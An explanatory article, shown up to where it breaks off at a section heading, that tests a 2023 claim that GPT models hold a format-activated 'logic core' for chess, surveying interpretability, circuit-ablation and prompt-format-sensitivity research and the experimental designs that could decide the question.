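# Do GPT-style language models contain a general logic component that certain input formats activate?

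## The "logic core" claim of 2023 and the background it needs

GPT-style language models are computer programs that continue text. They include OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT in spring 2023. People use these models for tasks that appear to need reasoning, such as arithmetic, programming and board games. How well a model does can depend on the format of the problem, or how the user writes it down. The same sum can be written in digits or in words, and a chess game can be given as a list of moves or as a coded picture of the board.

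There are two broad explanations for this. The model may contain a general logic component that some formats activate and others don't. Or it may contain a collection of narrower routines, each tied to the formats in which training produced it. If the first explanation is right, a model that fails at a problem may still be able to solve it when given the right format. If the second is right, success in one format is a poor guide to the model's performance elsewhere. A Twitter thread from May 2023 stated the first explanation unusually bluntly, with chess as its evidence.

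### The thread of 27 May 2023

An experimenter who posts as kenshin9000_ wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both follow a chess game "indefinitely deep into the game" if the user presented the information in a particular format that combined the moves played so far, the current position in a one-line code called FEN, and a list of the legal moves. The poster inferred from the results that GPT models have a "logic core" that users can activate by expressing a problem in certain exact representations.

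Language models of the time tended to play a reasonable opening and then make illegal moves, often with pieces that were no longer on the board. The poster said this began around move 14 and complained that a recent paper, on letting several models debate an answer, had stopped its chess tests at exactly that move. That estimate may be too low, since the forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* put the limit at about 20 to 30 moves for ChatGPT when it was given only a move list. The positions in the thread came from later than either estimate. The first screenshots showed games at moves 149 and 41, and four further examples came from moves 38, 58, 73 and 121. Both models produced legal moves in those four, and the poster thought GPT-4's answers were clearly better.

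In one chat the poster had GPT-3.5 regenerate its answer 17 times, to see whether it would start inventing things about the board. All 17 moves were legal and, in the poster's judgement, decent. The poster also reported draws "at low rates" against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The opponent was Stockfish 8, an old version, running on a single processor core with half a second per move and 16 megabytes of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. In those games, an external program written by GPT-4 gave the language model a more detailed description of the board than the published prompts did.

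The poster attributed one layout's success and another's failure to the training data. In this account, models learn some types of logic in a specific format and order, and a user can reach that logic only by presenting a problem the same way. The cause is probably statistical and related to the percentage of each format in the training text. The poster added that the models must be reasoning on new material, since there are vastly more possible chess games than recorded ones. The description of "some types of logic", each with its own point of entry, sounds closer to the patchwork than to a "core", which suggests a single thing behind many abilities.

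The 17 regenerated answers are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that makes an illegal move one time in 50 would still give 17 legal answers in a row about 71% of the time, but it would get through a 40-move game without making an illegal move only about 45% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, 17 legal answers are compatible with an illegal-move rate as high as 16%. The answers also all concern the same position, so they mostly measure how consistent the model's output is there. The prompt also listed the legal moves, which *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found to be critical help in training two small models on chess.

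The late positions have a similar weakness. If the user supplies the current position at every turn, the model doesn't need to keep track of 149 moves, and a position from move 149 may be no harder than one from move 20. It could well be easier, since fewer pieces are left.

The draws would be much better evidence, but the poster gave neither the number of games nor a rate. The helper program also makes the draws harder to interpret, because a description that points out which pieces are under attack already contains part of the analysis. The thread does not show what the fuller descriptions contained, so we can't tell how much the program contributed and how much the model did.

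The poster openly reports several failures. In some chats the models hallucinated, making confident false statements about the board or proposing illegal moves, and GPT-3.5 did so much more often than GPT-4. The remedy was to tell the model that the move was illegal and paste in the information again from the FEN line onwards, which worked within three tries in most cases. Sometimes a model described the board wrongly and still chose a decent move. This is awkward for the theory, because if the model chose the move by reasoning about the board, it is hard to see how it could choose well with a mistaken picture of it. The description and the move may come from separate processes inside the model, but the poster did not test this in the thread.

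Other users asked how far the ability extended. One objected that following a chess game deep into play was still chess, and that the real test was a game with slightly different pieces on a board of another size. The poster replied that the models could handle this too and promised a demonstration. Asked about tic-tac-toe, the poster shared one successful chat but conceded that the method was "not stable yet". The poster planned to move on to Go after chess.

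### What became of the promised results

The poster promised findings and code in about a week, then asked for another week. Neither the code nor the full results can be found. The only evidence available is a set of screenshots and shared chats that the experimenter selected, with no count of failed attempts.

In the Manifold prediction market *By when will LLM chess bots beat other engines?*, traders bet on when "Kenshin9000 (or anyone)" will defeat Stockfish, or whichever engine is then the best, with an engine based on a language model. The market was still open in July 2025, when traders gave this a 1% chance of happening by the end of that year and a 20% chance by 2100. The new engine must be rated above the best existing one, which is much harder than achieving the draws claimed in the thread, so the low odds are little evidence about whether those draws took place.

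Two other reports from the period bear more directly on the thread, and neither supports its claim. Slatton (2023) tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4 using long prompts, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. A commenter under the forum post *A chess game against GPT-4*, who had run hundreds of games through an API, got better play from the move record alone than from FEN or from the two together. Neither of them used kenshin9000_'s exact layout, and a defender who holds that only that layout works can dismiss any test that used another.

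### How a GPT-style model produces an answer

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The same problem written in two formats therefore gives the model two different inputs. For example, "12 + 7" and "twelve plus seven" mean the same thing but share almost no tokens.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so a user can regenerate an answer and get a different one, as kenshin9000_ did 17 times.

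The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each point, adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Training reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Nobody programs in the rules of chess, but if the text contains many games, the model is trained to predict their moves. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, a common format for game records.

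In IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, a commentator named Hay argues that chess does not work by next-token prediction because the game has "too many combinations". kenshin9000_ drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. The dispute is about which computation inside the model produces the prediction. The training objective leaves that open, because it only determines what the model is rewarded for.

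A base model has only been through pretraining, and it continues whatever text it gets. To make a chat model, the developer trains it further on conversations and on human ratings of its answers, so that it responds to requests. Models with this kind of further training are called "instruction-tuned", which *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) explains as aligning a model to follow human instructions. The distinction matters because the thread relied on ChatGPT conversations. A chat model receives a chess record inside a dialogue, which changes the format, and the further training may also have changed what the model does with the record. In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of chatting. It played well, and Slatton concluded that his earlier failure was due to the chat models.

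### What is inside the model

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (thousands of them in a large model). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

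A neuron is one hidden unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. It computes

a = f(w · x + b)

where x is the incoming vector, w and b are weights fixed in training, and f is a simple function that typically holds the output at or near zero unless its input is large enough. The result a is the neuron's activation. People also use "activations" more loosely for all the intermediate values in the model, including the vectors between layers.

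After training, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, and only the activations change. An input format can therefore produce activations that use machinery already in the weights, but it can't add a new ability to the model. In this sense, the idea of "activating" a logic core is meaningful and could be literally true.

A circuit is the set of internal units that a model relies on for a particular task. In a circuit for addition, some units might carry the two numbers to the place where the answer has to appear, and others might combine them. If there is a logic core, it should show up as a circuit, or part of one, that the model relies on across many formats and kinds of problem. The thread contains no such evidence and could not have, because outside users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could see the output text but not the activations. Researchers can look for such a circuit in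 models with openly published weights.

### Four ways to write down chess

Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column, a to h, and a number for its row, 1 to 8, counted from White's side. Take a game in which both players advance the pawn in front of the king by two squares and White then brings out a knight. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) uses this opening as its example of notation, and here it is in each of the four systems:

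| Notation | What it records | The example |
|---|---|---|
| PGN (Portable Game Notation) | a whole game, as a numbered list of moves | `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3` |
| SAN (Standard Algebraic Notation) | one move, by piece and destination | `e4`, `e5`, `Nf3` |
| UCI (Universal Chess Interface) | one move, by starting square and destination | `e2e4`, `e7e5`, `g1f3` |
| FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) | one position | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` |

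A PGN file normally lists a game's moves in SAN and may also include the players' names, the event and comments.

In SAN, `Nf3` means that a knight moves to f3, and the reader has to work out which knight from the board. The UCI equivalent, `g1f3`, gives both the starting and ending squares. *ChessQA* (2025), a test of chess understanding, uses UCI because it identifies the move without reference to the board. However, UCI is probably less familiar to language models. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* considers it plausible that SAN was far more common than UCI in training data, though this is a guess rather than a count.

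A FEN string has six fields, which *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) lists in order. The first gives the pieces row by row from row 8 down to row 1, with capitals for White, lowercase letters for Black and digits for runs of empty squares. In the example, `4p3` means four empty squares, a black pawn and three more empty squares. The `b` means that Black is to move, and `KQkq` means that both players may still castle on either side. The dash means that no square is open to an en passant capture, a special pawn move. The last two fields give the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move (here one) and the number of the current full move (here two).

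A PGN record determines the position, but different records can lead to the same position. White could have reached this one by moving the knight first and the pawn second. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that FEN carries no history, while PGN carries the history but requires the reader to replay the moves to find where the pieces stand. A model given only PGN must either do something equivalent to that replaying or respond without working out the position. The thread's layout supplied both the move history and the position.

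### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where only differences between ratings carry meaning. A player rated R₁ should score, on average, a share of the points equal to

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

against an opponent rated R₂, with a draw counting as half a point. An advantage of 200 points predicts a score of about 76%, and 400 points about 91%. A beginner may stand below 1000, grandmasters stand at 2500 or more, and Magnus Carlsen's record for a human is 2882. Slatton put GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at around 1800, a respectable club player.

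The formula also gives a rough idea of the rating that draws against Stockfish would imply. If the weakened Stockfish 8 played at 3000, a figure assumed only for illustration, a player rated 1000 should score about one point in 100,000 games. A player who drew one game in a hundred and lost the rest would be rated roughly 2080. The formula is unreliable across gaps this wide, and engine ratings are only loosely comparable to human ones. Still, even a very low rate of draws would have put the poster's system above the 1800 that Slatton measured four months later for a model he considered far better than the chat versions. Either the layout brought out a great deal of hidden strength or the helper program supplied much of the playing strength, and we can't tell which without the code and the number of games.

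## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Even if we had the missing code and game records, we could not say whether GPT-4 has a "logic core", because the phrase covers three claims. The first, reuse, is that the model solves a problem with the same internal machinery whichever format the user writes it in. The second, breadth, is that this machinery serves different kinds of reasoning, so that the model uses some of the same units for chess and for arithmetic. The third, gating, is that the format determines whether the model uses the machinery at all.

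Any of these claims can be true without the others. Reuse would be true without breadth if a model used one set of units for sums in digits, in words and in code, but for nothing else. A model could also have machinery that handles both arithmetic and logic puzzles, but only when the user writes them as Python code, and then breadth would be true and reuse false. Both could be true and gating false if the model used the machinery in every format but still failed in some because it misread the question. The thread's point about each format's share of the training data concerns how gating came about, and it could be wrong even if the other three claims are right.

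The reuse claim fails if researchers can disable the units the model uses for one format and it still solves the same problems in the other formats. The breadth claim fails if they can disable the units it uses for chess and leave every other kind of reasoning intact. The gating claim fails if the logic component is just as active when the model gets a problem wrong as when it gets it right.

Anyone testing for breadth has to decide beforehand what counts as a different kind of reasoning. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) group arithmetic, logic and reading computer code as "formal reasoning", separate from language, social reasoning and physical reasoning. A component used only for arithmetic and code would be narrow under this grouping, but broad if the two were counted as different kinds of reasoning. Since kenshin9000_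 wrote of common sense as well as logic, a fair test should probably go beyond formal reasoning.

### Five rival accounts

The least interesting explanation of a right answer is recall, which means the model produces it because the same or nearly the same text was in its training data. Recall is especially plausible for small sums, because there are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers and a large collection of internet text could well contain most of them.

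A rule of thumb is a learned shortcut that gives right answers on a limited range of inputs without carrying out the general procedure. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" that is neither memorisation nor a robust algorithm. One neuron in the open model Llama3-8B, for example, was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more probable. Such a rule can't find the answer alone, but several can together. For "226 − 68 =", 158 is the only number that fits a rule for answers between 150 and 180, a rule for answers ending in 8 and a rule for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

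A format-bound routine is a procedure that works on new problems but only in one format. For example, a model might have learned to add digits column by column but have no equivalent procedure for number words. Counting in models that take both images and text may be another example. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compares the circuits for counting in text and in pictures, and finds that the parts of the model that matter at each position in the input differ between the two.

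A domain component is internal machinery that a model uses for one kind of reasoning, such as arithmetic, across several input formats. A general component is machinery that the model uses across different kinds of reasoning as well as different formats. Only a general component would count as a "logic core".

Format gating can occur with either a domain component or a general one, since a model could leave either unused. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, ask whether a model that fails in one format is using a different circuit or the same circuit in a different state of activation. Their results on arithmetic favour the same circuit, which would support gating of a domain component but not the existence of a general logic component. The task matters as well as the format, since Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic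 and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found that the same expression engaged different circuits depending on whether the model had to calculate it or spell it out.

The five accounts overlap somewhat. A domain component could consist of rules of thumb, and Naganna and colleagues found rule-of-thumb neurons that Llama models use for digits, Python code and word problems. Finding that a model uses the same units for two formats is therefore evidence of sharing, but not evidence that those units carry out a general procedure.

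### What each account predicts

| Test | Recall | Rules of thumb | Format-bound routine | Domain component | General component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems in the working format | Fails | Succeeds where the rules apply | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The same problems in a new format | Succeeds only if the training text had them in that format | Succeeds if the rules respond to that format too | Fails | Succeeds unless gated | Succeeds unless gated |
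| A changed rule | Gives the old answer | Gives the old answer | Uncertain | Uncertain | Succeeds, in several kinds of reasoning |
| Circuit overlap between formats | Low | Low or high | Low | High where the model succeeds | High where the model succeeds, and between kinds of reasoning too |
| Ablation (disabling the units behind one format) | Particular answers disappear | The problems those rules cover suffer | Only that format suffers | The domain suffers in every format; other reasoning survives | Several kinds of reasoning suffer; grammar survives |
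| A few examples of a rare format | Learns only those examples | Patchy gains on new problems | Slow, because the routine has to be learned again | Fast within the domain | Fast in several kinds of reasoning |

The last row uses a distinction from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) between eliciting an ability that a model already has and teaching it one that it lacks. Before any extra training, both kinds of model may fail every problem, but they should improve at different speeds once training starts.

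If the ability is already there, an example may only need to settle which of the model's abilities the user wants. With m equally likely candidates, an example that rules out all but one removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, so in principle a single example can settle a choice among 1,024 candidates (10 bits). An absent ability has to be put together from its parts. If it has n parts and each training example shows one of them at random, the model will need

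n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

examples on average before it has seen them all.

Suppose we write sums with ten invented symbols in place of the digits. A model that can connect the symbols to an existing addition component only has to learn what the ten symbols mean, and it would see them all after about 29 examples. A model without that connection has to learn the sum of every pair of symbols, and it would need about 519 examples to see all 100 pairs. These numbers are only illustrative, because a real example shows several symbols at once and a network may need to see each of them many times. But a gap roughly that large should be visible in an experiment.

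Donoway and colleagues measure what training adds with the quantity

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss (−log p for the correct answer) on example i before it trains on that example, and L is the average loss of the finished model on fresh problems. When a model is learning something new from many parts, they expect EDL per example to rise for a while as the parts come together. With an ability that was already there, most of the gain should come early. This reasoning comes from simplified models of learning. They also warn that a model quickly learns how to lay out its answers, which can look like a sudden gain in ability, so the experimenter should score only the answer itself. It would also make sense to give the same training to a model that can't add in digits either, to see how fast the ability grows from nothing.

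### One sum in two formats

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, use the sum 44 + 22 to illustrate a common failure: models that are good at arithmetic in digits get many more problems wrong in words. Suppose that a model completes "44 + 22 =" correctly but fails on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", and that the same thing happens with a few hundred similar pairs, so that luck is not the explanation.

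This result is consistent with nearly every explanation in the table. Recall fits because the digit version is probably far more common in text. Rules of thumb fit if the neurons behind them respond to digits but not to number words. A format-bound routine would produce exactly this pattern, and a domain or general component remains possible if the format determines whether it activates. The result is evidence only against a component that works equally well in every format, and even that could be present if the model has trouble reading number words or writing out the answer.

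The reading problem is the easiest to check. Kisako and colleagues had five models turn expressions such as "two times one plus three" into digits without calculating them, and all five did so almost without error. But the researchers scored only the first token of the answer, which a model can get right by reading a single word. A stricter check would require the whole expression to be correct.

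Recall is an implausible explanation if the model also solves sums it is unlikely to have seen. There are 729 million ways to add three three-digit numbers, so a model that gets most of a random sample right when they are written in digits can hardly have memorized them all.

Rules of thumb are harder to exclude, but it helps to ask the model to add in base 8, where each column carries at eight instead of ten. The original sum, 44 + 22, is a bad choice because the answer is written 66 in both bases. A better choice is 47 + 25, which gives 72 in base 10 and 74 in base 8. A model that reliably solves such sums in base 8 is doing more than applying rules of thumb for ordinary addition. Failure would be less informative, since a good routine for base 10 may have no way of changing the base.

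None of these tests can distinguish a routine that works in only one format from a gated component, meaning a general one that only certain formats activate. To do that, researchers have to look inside the model, especially when it gets a word problem right. If it has a gated arithmetic component, it should use the units that handle sums written in digits more on the word problems it gets right than on those it gets wrong. If the routine works only on digits, those units should make no difference to whether the model solves word problems. de Varda and colleagues found the pattern expected from gating. Models almost always failed when the digit circuit was inactive, but an active circuit did not guarantee success. Gating would therefore explain only some of the failures.

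The few-example test is a second way to distinguish the two. After brief training on sums written in number words, a model with a gated component should improve quickly on sums it was not trained on, while a model with a routine for digits alone should take much longer.

We would disable the units the model uses for the digit sums, then test it on chess, logic puzzles and everyday physical reasoning. If the component is general, the model should get worse at all of these as well as at arithmetic. A decline in arithmetic alone would mean that the component is specific to arithmetic.

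### What counts as a component

Whether a set of units counts as a "component" depends on the effect of disabling them. The units need not be neighbouring neurons or make up a layer that does nothing else. Han and colleagues found that different kinds of reasoning relied on largely different neurons, even though these neurons were mixed together in the same layers.

A set of units is therefore a component for certain abilities if disabling it clearly harms those abilities, in every format in which the model has them, and largely spares the others. The last condition rules out sets such as the entire first layer, since disabling it would presumably wreck arithmetic, chess and grammar alike. Disabling a general logic component must harm several kinds of reasoning, but abilities that need little reasoning, such as making a verb agree with its subject, should survive. In the ablations by Han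 and colleagues, the harm mostly stayed within one kind of reasoning, which looks more like a set of domain components.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits against three ideals: the circuit alone should perform as well as the whole model, the rest of the model should retain nothing relevant to the task, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. The two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met all three. Of the four circuits from trained models, one met the last two ideals, one met only the last, and two met none. Requiring all three would therefore rule out nearly every known circuit. A more sensible criterion seems to be whether disabling the units does much more harm than disabling the same number of random ones, and whether the harm falls mainly on the claimed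 abilities.

Mixing tasks before looking for a circuit can also make a shared component appear where there is none. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed addition with a task about which object is in which box. They scored each circuit so that 1 means it reproduces the full model's behaviour and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. In a Llama model, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither circuit worked on the other task. Yet a circuit from an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Most of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed result could easily take it for a single mechanism. Locating the units in one format and then testing them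 in another guards against this mistake.

Low overlap can mislead in the other direction. A common measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets that each contain 1% of a model's units would have an overlap of only about 0.005, so a value of 0.1 can look small and still be far above chance. Wording can also lower overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which different prompt templates for a single task produced systematically different circuits. A test should therefore compare the overlap between digits and words with the overlap between two wordings that both use digits. Even a low value by that standard would not prove that the circuits are independent, because a few important connections may support several tasks, as Kisako and colleagues point out.

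### Why one working format is not enough

kenshin9000_'s main evidence was that the models could play chess in one particular layout. A result changes the relative odds of two accounts by the ratio

P(result | general component) / P(result | format-bound routine)

Both accounts predict success in the layout that works, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. More games in the same layout would strengthen the case against recall but wouldn't change this ratio. To change it, we need a result that one account predicts and the other doesn't, such as a drop in arithmetic performance after researchers disable the units the model uses for chess.

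Freedom to choose the layout makes the claim even harder to test. A defender can blame any failure on the layout, as with Slatton's chess bot, and an experimenter who tries many layouts will eventually get an impressive run by chance. If 20 useless layouts each have a 10% chance of producing such a run, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will. A defender can avoid both difficulties by naming the layouts, the test problems and the pass mark beforehand. The games the poster promised on boards of other sizes would have been a better test than more ordinary chess, since they change the rules. But success there could still have come from a component that serves only board games.

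## Comparing formats while the problem stays the same

kenshin9000_'s layout supplied the position and the legal moves as well as the move record, so the models may have played better because of this extra help and not because of the format. To measure the effect of the format, an experimenter has to change the way the problem is written down and keep everything else the same.

### Building the comparison

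The safest way to get equivalent versions of a problem is to generate them all from one specification. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) does this for word problems. Each problem starts as a small program with exact numbers and one exact answer. Software then writes the problem in a standard form and in variants that express the same quantities differently, such as 1/2 for 0.5, 25% for 0.25, 8.23 × 10³ for 8230 or 200 centimetres for 2 metres. This produced 8,600 prompts from 3,600 problems, and nobody had to judge whether two versions had the same answer.

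*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for logic. Its problems consist of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and one of the tasks is to find values that satisfy every clause at once. The software writes the clauses in mathematical notation (`x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃`), in DIMACS, the format that logic-solving programs read (`1 -2 3 0`), and as two kinds of story about which cookies make which friends happy. For all four formats, the model has to answer with a string of 0s and 1s.

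The next step is to check that every version carries the same information. If a program can rebuild the specification from each version, no information has been lost. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 logic circuits in 15 notations, and the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-32B ranged from 100% to 12.5%. They state that all 15 are equivalent, but one of the worst results (21.25%) was for a "partial truth table", whose name suggests that something is left out, so it would be worth testing whether a program can rebuild the circuits from that notation.

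Such a test is harder when a language model rewrites the problems. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require each rewrite to keep the meaning, the constraints and the set of correct answers, and to reveal nothing that one would have to solve the problem to know. They screened the rewrites with fixed rules, then with GPT-4o, and had people check a sample. Two people who independently judged 240 rewrites agreed on 95% of them.

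Any worked examples in the prompt should be the same in each format. Length is harder to match. Yang and colleagues' prompts averaged about 250 tokens for Boolean expressions and nearly 2,000 for matrices. Length can't explain all of their results, since plain English took about twice as many tokens as the partial truth table and scored 88.75%. Still, an experimenter can add neutral text to the shorter version to test whether length alone lowers the score.

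Finally, the model should attempt the same problems in each format, and the analysis should compare the results problem by problem. The usual method is McNemar's test, which looks only at the problems that the model solves in one format and not in the other. Suppose there are n of these, and k is the number in the smaller group. If the format made no difference, the n problems should divide between the two groups like coin flips, so the probability of a division at least this uneven is

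p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i problems out of n (and p is capped at 1). In Atta-Duncan's data, the model Mistral Small 4 solved 119 problems only in the standard form and 26 only with fractions, which is far too uneven to be chance.

The paired results also show changes that don't appear in the averages. When Atta-Duncan replaced decimals with percentages, Mistral's accuracy on 1,000 problems fell by only 0.2 points, but 86 results changed, 44 from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be random, because Mistral also changed one answer in ten when Atta-Duncan repeated identical prompts. Running each format twice would show how much of the change is due to the format.

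### How far trivial formatting moves the score

Accuracy can vary a great deal even when prompts differ only in punctuation. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. This is the most useful recent figure for judging claims about format, because a separator contains no information about the problem. If one layout beats another by 20 points, the gap could have an equally trivial cause.

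Sclar and colleagues (2024) found gaps between formats of up to 76 points for the open model LLaMA-2-13B and up to 56 points for GPT-3.5. The typical gap is much smaller. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the median for GPT-3.5 across 53 tasks and 320 formats was only 6.4 points.

Some of the gap between the best and worst of many formats may also be luck. Suppose ten formats all have a true accuracy of 50%, and an experimenter tests each on a different set of 100 problems. On average, the best format would score about 15 points higher than the worst by chance alone. Using the same problems in every format reduces this noise, and testing on a second set of problems shows whether the top-scoring format still does better than the others.

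*Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy varied substantially between equivalent statements of the same maths problems even when the models chose tokens deterministically, so randomness in choosing tokens isn't the only cause. The effect also occurs in stronger models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed even the ranking of the models.

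The closest evidence for the two models in the thread is a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML by He and colleagues. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that they found no format that was best everywhere, and that the more capable model was less sensitive to format but still affected by it. A supporter of the "logic core" should therefore test several trivial variants of each layout. If the favoured layout does better only with one particular arrangement of line breaks, there is little reason to explain the result by a logic component.

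### Other reasons for a gap

An input format can give the model part of the solution. To find the output of a logic circuit, the model has to evaluate the gates in an order that makes each gate's inputs available. Boolean expressions already imply this order, as Yang and colleagues point out, but with a list of connections the model has to work it out. Qwen3-32B scored 100% with the expressions and 90% with the connections, but this doesn't show that expressions activate a better reasoning component. A fairer test would list the connections in the order of evaluation.

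The model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, may also split one format badly. If it cuts 12345 into "123" and "45", the digits in a token no longer match fixed places such as hundreds and tens. Singh and Strouse (2024) found that the way a model groups digits affects its arithmetic. Atta-Duncan cites their result but warns that his experiment can't show whether tokenization is responsible, because he didn't vary the tokenizer. One could check by putting spaces between the digits in the strong format, which changes the tokens but not the numbers.

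Some formats also require an extra decoding step. One of Atta-Duncan's problems asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral multiplied correctly but answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. Its accuracy on problems with converted units was 69.9%, and 265 of its 301 wrong answers were off by exactly a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. The multiplication may be correct in such cases, but the version in centimetres requires a conversion that the version in metres doesn't, so two formats with the same answer can require different amounts of work.

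The scoring can create a gap too. When numbers appeared in scientific notation, the models often answered in the same notation, which Atta-Duncan's scoring program couldn't read. Mistral's score rose from 0.5% to 99.6% after he corrected the scoring. A larger version of the open model Qwen3.5 reached the length limit before completing 110 of its 1,000 responses. It scored 88.6% overall but 99.6% on the responses it finished.

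### Constraints on how the answer must be written

The scientific notation result shows how a change to the input can also change the output, so experimenters should vary the two separately. They can give the problem in either of two input formats and ask for the answer in either of two output formats, which makes four conditions. Trouble reading one input format should hurt performance with both output formats, while trouble writing one output format should hurt performance with both input formats.

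Answer formats can also change the task. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in and open-ended versions of the same questions. A multiple-choice question supplies candidate answers, so the model may only need to check them. Zhao and colleagues avoided multiple choice partly because checking a proposed solution to a logic problem is much easier than finding one.

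*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) studies only output constraints. The main experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on five benchmarks: school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-Hard), logical deduction, tracking shuffled objects, and graduate-level questions from MMLU-Pro. The models either reasoned freely or had to fill in a long template in JSON or XML, two notations for structured data. The template had fields for the known values, the approach, the checked steps and the answer. In a control condition, the models were prompted to give the same information in ordinary prose.

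On school maths, JSON changed accuracy by at most four points. The results on competition maths were very different (percentages of problems solved):

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | – | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

The prose control suggests that the longer instructions lowered Haiku's and GPT-4o-mini's scores by eight or nine points and that the template lowered them by considerably more. Fan argues that filling in the template competes with reasoning for the model's limited capacity, so only a model with spare capacity can do both. Letting the models reason first and fill in JSON afterwards recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

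The title claims more than this. Haiku solved 90.3% of the competition problems with a light JSON template and 55.3% of the same problems with the heavy one, so the format clearly matters. When the template had room only for the answer, GPT-4o fell to 17% while GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7%, although the two models were about equally accurate when they could reason freely. Fan sets this case aside because the template suppresses reasoning instead of competing with it, but suppressing reasoning is also an effect of format.

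The evidence for Fan's capacity theory is mixed. On average across models and tasks, higher accuracy in free reasoning went with a smaller loss under JSON. But on competition maths, Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate in free reasoning, and Haiku lost 36 points under JSON while Sonnet lost less than one. Fan replies that Sonnet had more capacity to spare, since it used a median of 94 tokens on problems where Haiku used 665. However, most of Haiku's loss came from the experiment's limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which 49% of its JSON responses reached. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its JSON accuracy rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below free reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's loss is much better evidence for Fan's theory, because none of its responses reached the original limit and raising it barely helped.

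Sonnet's apparent immunity is also less certain than it looks in the table. In a separate set of runs, it solved 93% of the problems with the heavy template, but only 60% and 63% in later repeats. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's system. That may be right, since the other conditions stayed stable, but the experiments don't establish it. On AIME, a harder maths competition, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points lower with JSON than with free reasoning. It solved ten problems only in free reasoning and three only in JSON, a difference that could well be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

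"Capacity and format" would be a better title. The study also provides little evidence about whether some inputs activate a logic component, since the format of the problems themselves never changed. For that question, it mainly shows that the answer format or a token limit can make a model fail a problem it is able to solve.

### The translation control

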